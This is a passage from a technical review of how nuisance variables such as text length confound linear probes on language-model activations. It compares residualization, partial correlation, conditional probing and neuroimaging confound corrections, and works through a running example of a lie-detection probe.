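The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the texts into a training set and a test set.
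2. On the training set, regress each dimension on length to get αⱼ and βⱼ.
3. Subtract the predicted values from the activations in both sets.
4. Train a new probe on the training residuals and test it on the test residuals.

On the training texts, no residual dimension correlates with length. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of these dimensions, so it doesn't correlate with length there either. But the adjustment removes only linear relationships. Some information about length remains if a dimension grows with the square of length, or if the model represents length along a curve, as Gurnee and colleagues found for the number of characters in a line.

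The regression also removes part of the concept whenever concept and length are correlated. Suppose again that h = C·u + L·v, where u and v are the directions in which concept and length move the activations. Regressing h on L alone gives the slope v + δu, with δ = cov(C, L) / var(L), and subtracting the fit leaves (C − δL)·u plus a constant. In the 1,000 texts δ is 0.6, so a probe along u has the score C − 0.6L. This score is uncorrelated with length across the dataset, but padding a short answer until it counts as long would still lower it by 0.6. A high AUROC for a residualized probe therefore shows that the concept is decodable beyond a linear effect of length, but not that the score stays the same when only length changes. In this simple model, regressing the activations on both C and L in the training set and then subtracting only the length term would leave C·u.

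Partial correlation adjusts the finished score instead of the activations, and needs no new probe. If r(s, C) is the correlation between the score and the concept, then the correlation with length held fixed is

r(s, C | L) = [r(s, C) − r(s, L)·r(C, L)] / √[(1 − r(s, L)²)(1 − r(C, L)²)].

For example, suppose the score correlates at 0.6 with the concept and at 0.8 with length, and the concept and length correlate at 0.6. The partial correlation between the score and the concept is (0.6 − 0.48) / 0.48 = 0.25, so length could account for most of the apparent relationship. Like residualization, partial correlation assumes straight-line relationships, either between the values or between their ranks.

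Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, used partial rank correlations to separate correlated attributes. People born later also start their careers later, so a probe for one year may be detecting the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the birth-year probe's output had a partial correlation above 0.3 with birth year, with career start held fixed. The career-start probe did worse at its own task, with a partial correlation below 0.2. But when applied to questions about birth year, the career-start probe predicted birth year better than the birth-year probe did, with a partial correlation above 0.4 when career start was held fixed.

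They conclude that the two years share much of the same space in the activations. But the questions changed along with the attribute, so the career-start probe may respond to whichever year the question asks for. Partial correlation can show that a probe is not specific to its concept, but it cannot show why.

### Conditional probing and encoding probes

Suppose that the activations and the nuisance variable each carry a different part of the information about the concept. A comparison of two separate classifiers can then be misleading. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed giving the nuisance variable to both:

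gain = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]).

Here B is the baseline information, h is the activation vector, and Perf is the performance of a probe trained on the combined input. The second probe gets zeros in place of the activations. The usual comparison, Perf(h) − Perf(B), gives the activations a lower score if they lack information that B already supplies.

The difference can reverse a conclusion. In the 1,000 texts, predicting the concept with no information leaves one bit of uncertainty per text, and knowing the length reduces this to 0.72 bits. If the activations contain only C − L, they equal 1 for the 100 short texts with the concept, −1 for the 100 long texts without it, and 0 for the other 800. A probe on these activations can classify the first 200 texts with certainty but does no better than chance on the rest, which leaves an average of 0.8 bits per text. By the usual comparison, the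 activations are worse than length. But adding them to length gives C exactly, so their score under conditional probing is the full 0.72 bits.

Hewitt and colleagues used word identity as the baseline, because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. They tested ELMo, an older language model with two layers that use context. By the usual comparison, the first of these layers had 0.20 bits of information about part of speech and the second had 0.16. After conditioning on the word-level layer, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline between the layers was a loss of information about word identity. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve such layers, part-of-speech information beyond word identity also lasted into deeper layers than the usual comparison suggested.

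Applying this method to length would mean setting B to the number of tokens. If the probe is linear, however, a single number may not be enough. When texts with the concept are either very short or very long, a linear function of length predicts almost nothing about the concept. Activations that encode a curved function of length would then improve the prediction, and this improvement would be mistaken for information beyond length. Supplying length as a set of bands would prevent most of this error. Even then, the gain measures how much the activations add when the probe also receives length as an input. It is weak evidence of how much an ordinary probe, trained on the activations alone, responds to length.

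*Encoding probes* predict a model's activations from features of the text, rather than the features from the activations. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) predicted activations from several sets of features at once, using a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. They then left out one set at a time and measured how much less of the variance in the activations the regression explained. If a feature helps predict activations only because it correlates with another feature still in the regression, leaving it out should make little difference.

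An ordinary probe could decode a property that contributed little to the activations. In a speech model trained further to identify speakers, the probe recovered speech sounds from the top layers with non-trivial accuracy. But removing the phonetic features from the encoding probe barely affected its fit in those layers, while removing speaker identity left almost all of the variance unexplained.

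In BERT, a text model, and in two speech models, adding either lexical or syntactic features improved the fit even when the other set was already included. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that the models encode syntax beyond what individual words reveal. But their syntactic features include the word's position and the number of words in the utterance, as well as parts of speech and tree depth, so some of the gain attributed to syntax could come from position or length. This could easily be tested by separating those two features from the rest.

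The size of a feature set also affects its measured contribution. When Shen and colleagues compressed the lexical features for one speech model from 100 dimensions to 25, the features' contribution fell to about 57% of its original value. Length is a single number analyzed alongside much larger sets, so a small contribution in such an analysis would not show that it is a harmless confounder. A probe can also be very sensitive to a direction that explains little of the variance.

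### Code correctness: length or difficulty?

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code, and predicts whether its first attempt will pass the tests. 178 attempts (40.1%) passed. Di Cicco averaged the results over 50 random splits, selected the layer using the training part of each split only, and repeated the residualization inside each split:

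| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.881 |
| Activations with prompt length residualized out | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

Prompt length can't account for this result. Three non-linear classifiers trained on length scored no higher than 0.657, so any non-linear information about length left in the residuals would be far too weak to produce 0.842. The same baseline had already ruled out length as the explanation for the original probe's 0.881. Residualization also shows that a probe can do nearly as well when it can't use the linear part of length. The drop of 0.039 doesn't measure how much the original probe relied on length, because the second probe is new and may put weight on different features.

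Task difficulty is a much more serious alternative explanation. The tasks come in easy, medium and hard tiers, and Di Cicco did not adjust for them. Suppose, for illustration, that each tier had 148 tasks and the model solved 119 of the easy ones, 49 of the medium ones and 10 of the hard ones, for a total of 178 successes, as in the study. A classifier given only the tier would have an AUROC of 0.84, the same as the residualized probe. The real differences between tiers may be smaller, but the reported results don't rule out this explanation.

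There is one attempt per task and the probe reads only the prompt, so it can only rank tasks by how likely the model is to solve them. That ranking could reflect something specific to this model, such as whether it knows the right algorithm, or features that make a task hard for any model. The design makes the second explanation hard to rule out, and Bulut's results favour it, at least in mathematics, where an early correctness probe fell to chance when comparing attempts at the same problem. Comparing tasks within each tier would help separate the two explanations. A stronger test would use other models' success rates on the same tasks as the baseline in conditional probing.

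Answer length may matter as well as prompt length. Di Cicco stopped each attempt after 1,024 tokens, so a task that needs a long solution would presumably count as a failure even if the model was approaching it correctly. Merzouk and colleagues found that activations at the end of a prompt carry some information about how long the answer will be. A probe could use this information to predict which attempts would be cut off, and residualizing on prompt length wouldn't prevent that.

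### Flawed methods in three domains

Pradhan and Goley studied how language models weigh conflicting sources. Their prompts are workplace message threads in which four people or organisations give different estimates of the same number, and one of them also describes the method behind its estimate. The method is sound in some threads and technical-sounding but wrong for the task in others. Pradhan and Goley used a difference-of-means probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt to tell the two kinds of thread apart. They trained the probe in one of three domains (venture capital, marketing or public health) and tested it in another, so that it couldn't succeed by relying on the vocabulary of one domain. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, the average AUROC over the six pairings of training and test domains was 0.92.

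The prompts with flawed methods were shorter in all three domains, so length was an obvious rival. Pradhan and Goley trained a length-only classifier, which reached 0.812 when they pooled its held-out predictions, with very different results by domain. They then removed a "length direction" from the activations, and the probe's cross-domain average fell to 0.79. Grouping their six results by the domain used for testing shows where the fall occurred:

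| Test domain | Prompt tokens, flawed / sound | Length alone | Probe | Probe without length direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | 379 / 384 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Marketing | 418 / 444 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Public health | 438 / 479 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

The length-only figures aren't directly comparable with the others because Pradhan and Goley trained and tested the length classifier within each domain, which is easier than transferring to a new one. They did not report how well length transfers, but it should transfer well, because a classifier with one input only has to learn whether shorter texts are more or less likely to be flawed, and the answer is the same in every domain. Averaging the three within-domain results gives a rough estimate of 0.76 for length across domains. This is close to the 0.79 that remains after removing the length direction, so comparing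 0.79 with 0.81, or even with 0.76, does not provide good evidence that the probe detects something other than length.

The venture-capital results are better evidence. Length was uninformative there, yet probes trained on the other two domains still averaged 0.83, and removing the length direction hardly changed this. In marketing and public health, where length was informative, removing it lowered the average by almost 0.2. This is roughly what one would expect from a probe that uses both length and some other difference between the texts. But the pattern comes from only six results on one model, and the two venture-capital results moved in opposite directions when the length direction was removed. One rose from 0.84 to 0.91, and the other fell from 0.83 to 0.73.

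Removing a direction is also weaker than residualization. Pradhan and Goley found the direction by predicting length from the activations, then projected it out. Suppose one dimension of the activations equals L + Z and another equals Z, where L is length and Z is unrelated to it. The best prediction of L is the first dimension minus the second. Projecting out that direction leaves only their sum, L + 2Z, which still rises with length. Residualizing each dimension on length would have left Z in both. So some of the remaining 0.79 could still come from length.

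Pradhan and Goley tested another nuisance variable, the density of technical jargon, in the way they should have tested length. They trained a classifier on jargon density in one domain and tested it in another. Its average AUROC was 0.333, well below chance, because flawed methods used more jargon than sound ones in two domains and less in the third. Jargon density therefore can't explain why the probe transfers. A length confound could transfer, because the difference in length was consistent across domains, though they suggest at one point that this consistency rules out a simple length confound.

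### Reasoning modes: removing the label along with the confounder

Residualization can also remove a probe's entire signal. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model has distinct internal representations of deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abductive reasoning is finding the best explanation for observations). They took 250 questions for each mode, using a different benchmark for each: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, a linear probe identified the mode with 100% accuracy (p < 0.0002 in a permutation test).

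Sahoo and colleagues then regressed the activations on the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. A probe trained on the residuals had an accuracy of about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They concluded that the separation was "entirely format-driven".

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the source and the label are the same variable under two names. Every LogiQA question has the label "deductive", and no other question does. Regressing the activations on the source predicts the mean activation of each benchmark, which is also the mean activation of each reasoning mode. Subtracting it leaves three classes with the same mean. A difference-of-means probe on the residuals is then exactly zero. Logistic regression does no better, since weights of zero already minimise its training objective when all the classes have equal means. (The regression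 that Sahoo and colleagues used has a penalty, so it may leave a small trace.)

Accuracy would fall to chance whatever the model represented. If one dimension of a model perfectly encoded only the reasoning mode, and not format, the source would still predict that dimension perfectly, so the residual would be zero and the probe would fail. Positivity fails completely here, and no adjustment for source can solve this. Sahoo and colleagues list as a limitation that the regression may remove genuine signal. They leave to future work the more informative version, which would adjust only for option count and response length.

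The 100% accuracy isn't evidence that the model represents reasoning modes either. The source and mode labels coincide, so probes for the two necessarily had identical accuracy. The study is good evidence that this design can't determine whether a model represents reasoning modes, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't represent them.

One of its baselines also appears to be wrong. A classifier that used only the number of answer options had a reported accuracy of 33.3%. Sahoo and colleagues describe this as partial separation of the modes, but it is exactly chance. The αNLI questions have two options and the others have four, so the classifier should identify all 250 αNLI questions and half of the other 500, for an accuracy of 66.7%. The number of options doesn't fully explain the probe's success, because a probe restricted to the two four-option benchmarks was also nearly perfect. Those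 benchmarks differ in topic, wording and layout, and any of these could be enough for a probe to separate them.

Sahoo and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the difference between modes. They added the vector that points from one mode's mean activation to another's while the model answered questions it had got wrong. With this vector, the model answered 40.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for random vectors of the same size. Five of the 20 random vectors did at least as well as the targeted one, which gives p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286. This null result is weak evidence, because the test used at most 15 questions and even a vector that beat all 20 random ones would have reached only p = 0.048.

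## Simulations and brain-decoding studies that test the adjustments

It is hard to tell from real data whether an adjustment for length has worked, because nobody knows how much of the probe's performance came from length. In a simulation, researchers choose how strongly the concept and the nuisance variable affect the data, so they can compare each adjustment's result with the correct answer. Brain-imaging researchers, whose classifiers predict a person's diagnosis or mental state from scans, have used simulations to test several of the methods that probing studies use. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) names head motion in the scanner as a possible confounder in models that predict Alzheimer's disease, autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

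The choice of adjustment can decide the result. In 2013, Todd and colleagues tried to decode which of two rules a person was following, and much of their success disappeared once they regressed reaction time out of the brain data. In 2014, Woolgar and colleagues adjusted for reaction time at an earlier stage of the analysis and still found widespread decoding. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2019) suggests that Todd and colleagues' correction may have removed more than reaction time.

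### Three corrections and a known answer

Snoek and colleagues tested the corrections on 217 brain scans, from which a classifier had to tell men from women. Men have larger brains on average, so brain size was the confounder. Without any correction, the classifier had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with chance at 0.5 here) of up to about 0.85, but brain size alone reached about 0.8. They compared three corrections:

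- Subsampling drops people until sex and brain size no longer have a statistically significant correlation.
- Whole-dataset regression residualizes the scans on brain size using everyone's data, and only then splits the data into training and test sets.
- Fold-wise regression estimates the effect of brain size from the training part of each split and subtracts it from both parts.

Their main simulation had 200 cases in two equal classes and five features, each a weighted sum of the class, the confounder and random noise. The confounder's correlation with the class was 0.65, about the same as in the scans. They varied how much of the link between features and class the confounder shared. Further simulations used only noise as features, so the correct accuracy was 50%.

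| Correction | Brain scans | Simulation, no real effect | Simulation, real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | Often better than uncorrected | At chance | Better than uncorrected if the confounder is weak |
| Whole-dataset regression | Often below chance | Below chance with many features | About right |
| Fold-wise regression | About 0.70 | At chance | About right |

Snoek and colleagues recommend fold-wise regression, the only one of the three that gave plausible results throughout.

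### Why accuracy can fall below chance

An accuracy well below 50% is strange, because a classifier that has learned nothing should be right half the time. Whole-dataset regression causes it by linking the test set to the training set. In the extreme case, where the confounder is identical to the label, regressing it out of all the data gives the two classes equal means on every feature. Suppose there are 50 lies and 50 honest answers, and the training set has 45 of each. If the lies in the training set happen to average 0.1 higher on some feature, the five held-out lies must average 0.9 *lower* than the five held-out honest answers for the overall means to be equal. The classifier learns the chance difference in the training set, which is reversed in the test set, so its accuracy falls below 50%.

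This effect is smaller for weaker confounders and grows with the number of features. In the simulations, accuracy fell to 0% with 1,000 noise features and a confounder identical to the label. Some probing datasets have only a few hundred texts, while the activations have thousands of dimensions, so this error could easily hide a concept that the activations encode. Fitting the regression on the training set alone, as Di Cicco did for code correctness, prevents the error.

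### Does subsampling inflate the result?

Snoek and colleagues reject subsampling because they think it tends to remove the cases that are hard to classify. They illustrate this with the most extreme of 1,000 simulated datasets, where subsampling raised accuracy from 0.589 to 0.801. The classifier got 75% of the dropped cases wrong and 20% of the rest.

However, the same pattern appears when a confounder hides a real effect. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, 400 of the 500 lies are long and 400 of the 500 honest answers are short. Let a probe's score be C − L, so that lying raises it and length lowers it. Long lies and short honest answers then all score 0, and the AUROC is only 0.68. Keeping 100 texts of each kind removes 300 long lies and 300 short honest answers, all of which have tied scores. The AUROC rises to 0.875, even though the texts to drop were chosen without using their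 scores.

This probably explains the results of the main simulation too. The simulation's settings imply that the confounder works against the class difference, as length does here, whenever its shared contribution (the "confound R²") is below about 0.17. Subsampling beat the uncorrected classifier only when the confound R² was below 0.15. Subsampling also stayed at chance when there was almost no real effect.

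So a higher AUROC on length-matched texts isn't necessarily an error. It measures how well the probe would do if length and the concept were unrelated, which may be better or worse than on the original mix. The stopping rule is a more serious weakness because it relies on a significance test. Subsampling one set of scans left 117 people, and in a sample that small, a correlation of about 0.15 would still count as non-significant. Researchers who match texts can balance the numbers exactly instead.

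### Running the same analysis on the nuisance variable

Balancing a whole dataset doesn't balance its parts. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, give an example with four scanning runs. Each run presents conditions A and B once, with A first in two runs and B first in the other two. If the brain signal depends only on order, and is 10 for the first item and 20 for the second, then A and B have the same mean, and a t-test correctly finds no difference.

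A classifier tested on one held-out run at a time gets every item wrong. If the held-out run has the order A–B, the training set has one run in that order and two in the reverse order. A's training values are 10, 20 and 20, and B's are 20, 10 and 10, so the classifier learns that high values mean A. It then mislabels both items in the held-out run, where A is 10 and B is 20. Holding out two runs at a time, one of each order, restores 50% accuracy.

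Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same full analysis on three substitutes for the brain data: variables of the experimental design (here, the order of presentation), other measurements such as reaction times, and random numbers. For a probe, the first check would replace each text's activations with its token count and keep the same splits, classifier and performance measure. Comparing only average lengths could miss the problem, as the t-test did.

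The second example from Görgen and colleagues had a different error. Seventeen people pressed a button with the left or right hand, with 12 left and 3 right presses in each run. The researchers averaged the data for each hand before classifying it. The classifier seemed to find information across the whole brain within two seconds, before blood flow could have responded to the press. When they ran the same analysis on random numbers, 33% of the results were significant instead of the expected 5%. Averages of 3 values vary more than averages of 12, and a linear classifier can exploit this by putting its threshold to one side of the common mean. Using equal numbers of presses reduced the false positives to 5.4%.

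Probes that use activations averaged over all of a text's tokens could have the same problem, because averages over short texts should vary more. Length could then raise a probe's accuracy even when short and long texts have the same mean activations. AUROC is less vulnerable because it is 0.5 whenever the scores of both classes are spread symmetrically around the same mean, whatever their variances.

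### What a linear correction leaves behind

Fold-wise regression still removes only linear effects, so it can leave behind length information that a model stores along a curve. Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the number of characters in a line this way. Gurnee and colleagues traced the curve by averaging the model's early activations for each count from 1 to 150, and it looks like a helix in its first three dimensions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a similar spiral in the open model Gemma 3 4B, but only in later layers. In Gemma's early layers the averages lie closer to a line, so a linear correction may work better at some layers than at others.

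A simplified curve shows what residualization would miss. Suppose lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 150, and two dimensions of the activations are cos(2πL/150) and sin(2πL/150). The cosine is high for very short and very long texts and low for medium ones, so it has no linear correlation with length, and residualization leaves it unchanged. The sine correlates with length, but residualization removes only 61% of its variance. Afterward, a linear regression would recover nothing about length from these two dimensions, but a nonlinear one could recover almost all of it.

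A *linear* probe can benefit from this remnant too. Suppose, as in the 1,000 texts, that 80% of the texts in the longer half are lies and 20% of those in the shorter half. The residualized sine alone then predicts lying with an AUROC of just over 0.62, although it depends only on length. Such a remnant could help a probe unless the proportion of lies rises linearly with length. Linear concept erasure has the same limitation. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve for the number of characters in a line, not for the length of a whole text, so the size of the problem for a typical probe is unknown.

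One solution is to make the correction nonlinear, for example by subtracting the average activation for each narrow band of lengths. Like linear residualization, this can remove part of the concept, so the averages should come from a training set in which lies and honest answers are equally common at every length.

### Corrections compared on real data

In *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022) made a different recommendation from Snoek and colleagues. They predicted drinking at age 22 from brain scans taken at 14, 19 and 22, with sex and recruitment site as confounders. For each correction, they checked whether the scans still predicted sex and site, and whether sex and site still predicted drinking.

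Even after linear regression to remove the confounder, nonlinear classifiers could in some cases still predict it from the scans. Subsampling removed the correlation between confounders and drinking, but it discarded data from about 100 to 250 people and left the main result non-significant. Rane and colleagues therefore chose oversampling, which balances the training data by repeating people from the under-represented groups. This has much the same effect as giving those people more weight, and neither method can balance the data if a group has no one in it.

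With this correction, Rane and colleagues predicted heavy drinking with 73% to 78% accuracy. But on sites absent from the training data, the classifiers' accuracy was close to chance and varied widely. They think the relationship between brain structure and drinking may differ between sites. A classifier that still relied on site would fail in the same way, so balancing the training data may not have solved the problem. The corresponding test for a probe is to hold out every text from one source.

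The two recommendations are compatible, because Snoek and colleagues used a linear classifier and Rane and colleagues got their best results from nonlinear ones. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) found a further problem for nonlinear classifiers. Adjusting features by linear regression can add information about the confounder, even when the regression is fitted only on training data. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, and is 1 in 60% of long texts and 40% of short ones. Subtracting these averages gives −0.6 or 0.4 for long texts and −0.4 or 0.6 for short ones, so every value now reveals whether the text is long.

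In one study, a classifier diagnosed ADHD from recorded speech with an AUROC of 0.71. Regressing out a depression score raised this to 0.91. The AUROC was still 0.84 when each speech feature was shuffled between people before the regression, which destroyed any real link to ADHD, so the regression itself must have leaked information into the features. The linear classifiers tested in the study did not benefit from such leaks.

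This complicates the sensible check of training a nonlinear model to predict length from the corrected activations. If the model succeeds, the correction may have either failed to remove some of the length information or introduced some. Repeating the test with activations shuffled before the correction can help distinguish the two, although Hamdan and colleagues found a case of leakage that ordinary shuffling did not reveal.

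### Testing the predictions instead

Another option is to leave the activations unchanged and adjust for the confounder when evaluating the probe's predictions. One such method, which Hamdan and colleagues credit to Dinga and colleagues (2020), estimates how much of the variance in the label the predictions explain beyond what the confounders explain. It resembles conditional probing, but evaluates the original probe's score instead of training a new probe. In the 1,000 texts, length explains 36% of the variance in lying. Adding a length-only score explains nothing more, while adding C explains the remaining 64%. Adding C + 0.5L instead also explains the remaining 64%, so this measure can't show whether a good probe's score partly depends on length.

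Spisak's "partial confounder test" can. It tests whether the predictions still depend on the confounder among cases with the same label. For a yes-or-no concept, a simple version has three steps:

1. Calculate how much of the variance in the probe's score length explains.
2. Shuffle the lengths among the lies, and separately among the honest answers, and calculate it again. This keeps the link between length and lying but breaks any other link between length and the score.
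3. Repeat the shuffle many times, and count how often the shuffled figure is at least as large as the real one.

The score C would pass the test because it is constant within each class, but C + 0.5L would fail because long texts score 0.5 higher in both classes. Spisak applied the full version of the test to models trained on brain data from 1,865 people and found that established corrections sometimes failed to remove the bias.

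A failed test doesn't prove that length itself affects the score, since long lies may also differ from short ones in topic or in how deceptive they are. With many thousands of texts, even a trivial dependence on length would be statistically significant, so its size is more informative than the p-value.

### How activations differ from brain scans

Brain scans are noisy, while a frozen model computes the same activations each time it processes the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. Token counts are also exact, whereas brain size is estimated from the scan. This makes corrections easier to fit for models, but it also lets a probe use traces of text length that would be too faint to detect in a scan.

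The more important difference is that researchers can produce new texts at will. Snoek and colleagues could not change the brain sizes of the people they scanned, but Gurnee and colleagues could change the character count at each word without changing the words, by wrapping the same passage at 28 different widths.

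## Experiments that plant a correlation in the probe's training data

Researchers who choose a probe's training texts can control how strongly a nuisance variable correlates with the concept. They plant a correlation, train the probe, and test it on texts where the correlation is absent or reversed. Because they know how strong the correlation was, they can measure how much of it the probe learned. There is also a theoretical reason to expect the probe to learn some of it even when doing so doesn't improve its accuracy.

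### Why a probe uses a feature it doesn't need

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied maximum-margin probes, which put the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest texts. That distance is the margin. Suppose the activations have only two dimensions, deception and length, both measured from their averages, and that there are four kinds of text:

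| Text | Deception | Length | Distance from boundary, deception only | Distance from boundary, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant short lie | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Subtle long lie | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Borderline short honest answer | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Clear long honest answer | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

A probe that uses only deception and one that weights deception and length equally both classify all four answers correctly. The first has a margin of 1 and the second a margin of 1.41, the largest possible, so maximum-margin training picks the second. If someone pads the borderline honest answer until its length exceeds 1, that probe will classify it as a lie.

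If the four kinds of text in this example are equally common, length doesn't predict lying, because half of the lies and half of the honest answers are long. But only the texts nearest the boundary affect the probe, and among those the lie is the long one.

The lemma of Kumar and colleagues says that a maximum-margin probe will give some weight to the nuisance features under these assumptions:

1. The activations are frozen and centred on zero, and the concept and the nuisance occupy separate dimensions.
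2. The concept's own features separate the classes perfectly.
3. Among the texts nearest the boundary of the best concept-only probe, a linear function of the nuisance features also separates the classes.

The proof tilts the concept-only probe slightly towards the nuisance. A tilt of 8 degrees reduces the weight on the concept by 1% but puts 14% of the original weight on the nuisance. The texts nearest the boundary move away from it, and all the others started far enough away to stay outside the original margin. In the example, this tilt already raises the margin from 1 to 1.13.

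The third assumption is strict. Kumar and colleagues prove that, when the concept occupies a single dimension, the probe ignores the nuisance unless this assumption holds. Adding one subtle short lie to the table, with deception 1 and length −1, would reduce the weight on length to zero.

Probes used in practice are less sensitive to single texts than a maximum-margin classifier is. Logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution if the classes are separable, there is no penalty on large weights, and training continues long enough. With a penalty, every text has some influence on the weights.

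Kumar and colleagues also propose a practical score. It compares a classifier's accuracy on the texts that break the correlation (here, short lies and long honest answers) with that of a clean classifier, trained on data where the nuisance never varies. The score is 0 if the two accuracies are equal and 1 if the first is zero. In a synthetic dataset with sentence length as the planted nuisance, the score correlated at 0.83 with how much a classifier's output changed when the researchers edited the length. (The paper's main use of the lemma is to show that erasing a concept with the help of probes can damage other features.)

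### Why large features have an advantage

The lemma doesn't say which of several correlated features a probe will favour. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that both maximum-margin training and the usual penalty favour directions in which the activations vary a lot. Let λₖ be the variance of the activations along direction k, and vₖ the weight on that direction after rescaling it to a variance of 1. The penalty is then proportional to

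Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ.

A nuisance with 25 times the variance of the concept can therefore make the same contribution to the score for 1/25 of the penalty.

In their simulation, a nuisance five times as large as the concept agreed with the label in 90% of 1,000 training examples. The remaining dimensions were noise, and with enough of them, logistic regression could classify most examples by the nuisance and use the noise to memorise the roughly 100 exceptions. This could easily happen with real probes, because activations often have more dimensions than the training set has texts. It also makes the single short lie above less reassuring, since a probe with many spare dimensions can fit such a text and still rely on the nuisance.

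Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. According to their formula for the whitened maximum-margin probe, flipping the nuisance in this simulation would move the score only about 2% as far as flipping the concept. Whitening requires no nuisance labels, but it removes the advantage of large features, so it could instead hurt a probe whose concept is a larger feature than the nuisance.

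### How much equally accurate probes can differ

Klein's counterexample, in which the scores T and T + 0.5N have the same AUROC, comes from a study that tested whether this happens with real activations. It used three collections of text and four pairs of concept and nuisance:

- in restaurant reviews, opinion of the service and opinion of the food
- in biographies, occupation (surgeon or nurse) and gender
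- in Amazon reviews, negative sentiment and the presence of a negation such as "not"
- in the same Amazon reviews, negative sentiment and first-person wording

For each pair of concept and nuisance property, Klein resampled the training texts so that the two labels agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of them. At 50%, the labels are uncorrelated. The probes used activations from seven layers of Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B, averaged over all tokens in each text. Klein trained 70 probes per pair, each on 2,000 texts, using three methods with various settings: difference of means, logistic regression and partial least squares (a regression on a few label-related directions). None of the probes used nuisance labels.

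The main measure is the effect of an edit that is meant to flip only the nuisance:

nuisance sensitivity = average change in score after the edit / average gap in score between the two classes.

Klein calculates the gap on test texts in which concept and nuisance are unrelated. A sensitivity of 0 means the edits cause no net change, and 1 means they move the score as far as changing the concept's class would. A positive value means the score moves in the direction of the training correlation. For example, T + 0.5N has a sensitivity of 0.5.

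Two other measures need nuisance labels but no edits. *Leakage* is how well the score predicts the nuisance among texts of the same class. *Conflict AUROC* is the AUROC for the concept on only the texts where concept and nuisance disagree. Neither measures how strongly the score depends on the nuisance. For the score T + aN, leakage is maximal for any positive a, however small. Conflict AUROC is 1 for any a below 1, and also for the score −N, which has no concept term.

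At 90% agreement, Klein found that Qwen probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best differed widely in nuisance sensitivity, from 0.54 to 0.83 on restaurant reviews and from 0.09 to 0.42 on biographies. On the reviews, rewriting what a customer said about the food moved the "service" score at least half as far as a change of class did. On the biographies, 65 of the 70 probes were equivalent to the best, which had an AUROC of 0.998, so choosing between them by accuracy is close to choosing at random. For Gemma, sensitivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.63 on the reviews and from 0.11 to 0.33 on the biographies.

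The next table gives the sensitivity of every Qwen probe whose AUROC is within 0.01 of the best. The "natural agreement" is an average over the two classes, calculated from the rates Klein reports for the original data.

| Concept and nuisance | Natural agreement | Trained at 50% | Trained at 70% | Trained at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 77% | 0.02 to 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.89 |
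| Occupation, gender | 88% | −0.04 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Sentiment, negation | 67% | −0.06 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Sentiment, first person | 49% | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.11 to 0.25 |

Training on data where the concept and the nuisance were unrelated removed most of the directional effect. The 90% column is realistic for the biographies but exaggerates the problem for the restaurant reviews, where the two naturally agree closer to 70% of the time. Even there, sensitivity reached 0.54.

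The last two rows show that the correlation in the training data matters more than any natural association. Negations are more common in negative reviews, while first-person wording is about equally common in positive and negative reviews. Yet at 90% agreement, the probes responded more to first-person wording (median sensitivity 0.12 to 0.17) than to negation (0.05 to 0.06).

Accuracy also didn't reliably show which probes were sensitive to the nuisance property. Among probes within 0.05 of the best AUROC, the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity at 90% agreement ranged from −0.61 on restaurant reviews to +0.38 on biographies, both for Gemma. The positive correlation depends on tiny differences in AUROC, because most of the probes it compares were near-perfect. Testing whether a probe responds to the concept didn't identify the sensitive probes either. Edits to the service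 opinion moved the scores of all near-best restaurant probes by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap, while their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

The results hold without averaging over tokens. When Klein used only each text's last token, as many probes do, the range for near-best Qwen probes on biographies widened to between 0.10 and 0.74.

### Choosing a better probe

Klein's rule selects the probe with the highest conflict AUROC on development data, rather than the highest ordinary AUROC. With Qwen and 90% agreement, this reduced the chosen probe's average sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 on restaurant reviews, from 0.22 to 0.13 on biographies and from 0.17 to 0.11 for first-person wording. Average AUROC fell by at most 0.012. The rule changed little for negation, where the usual choice was already insensitive.

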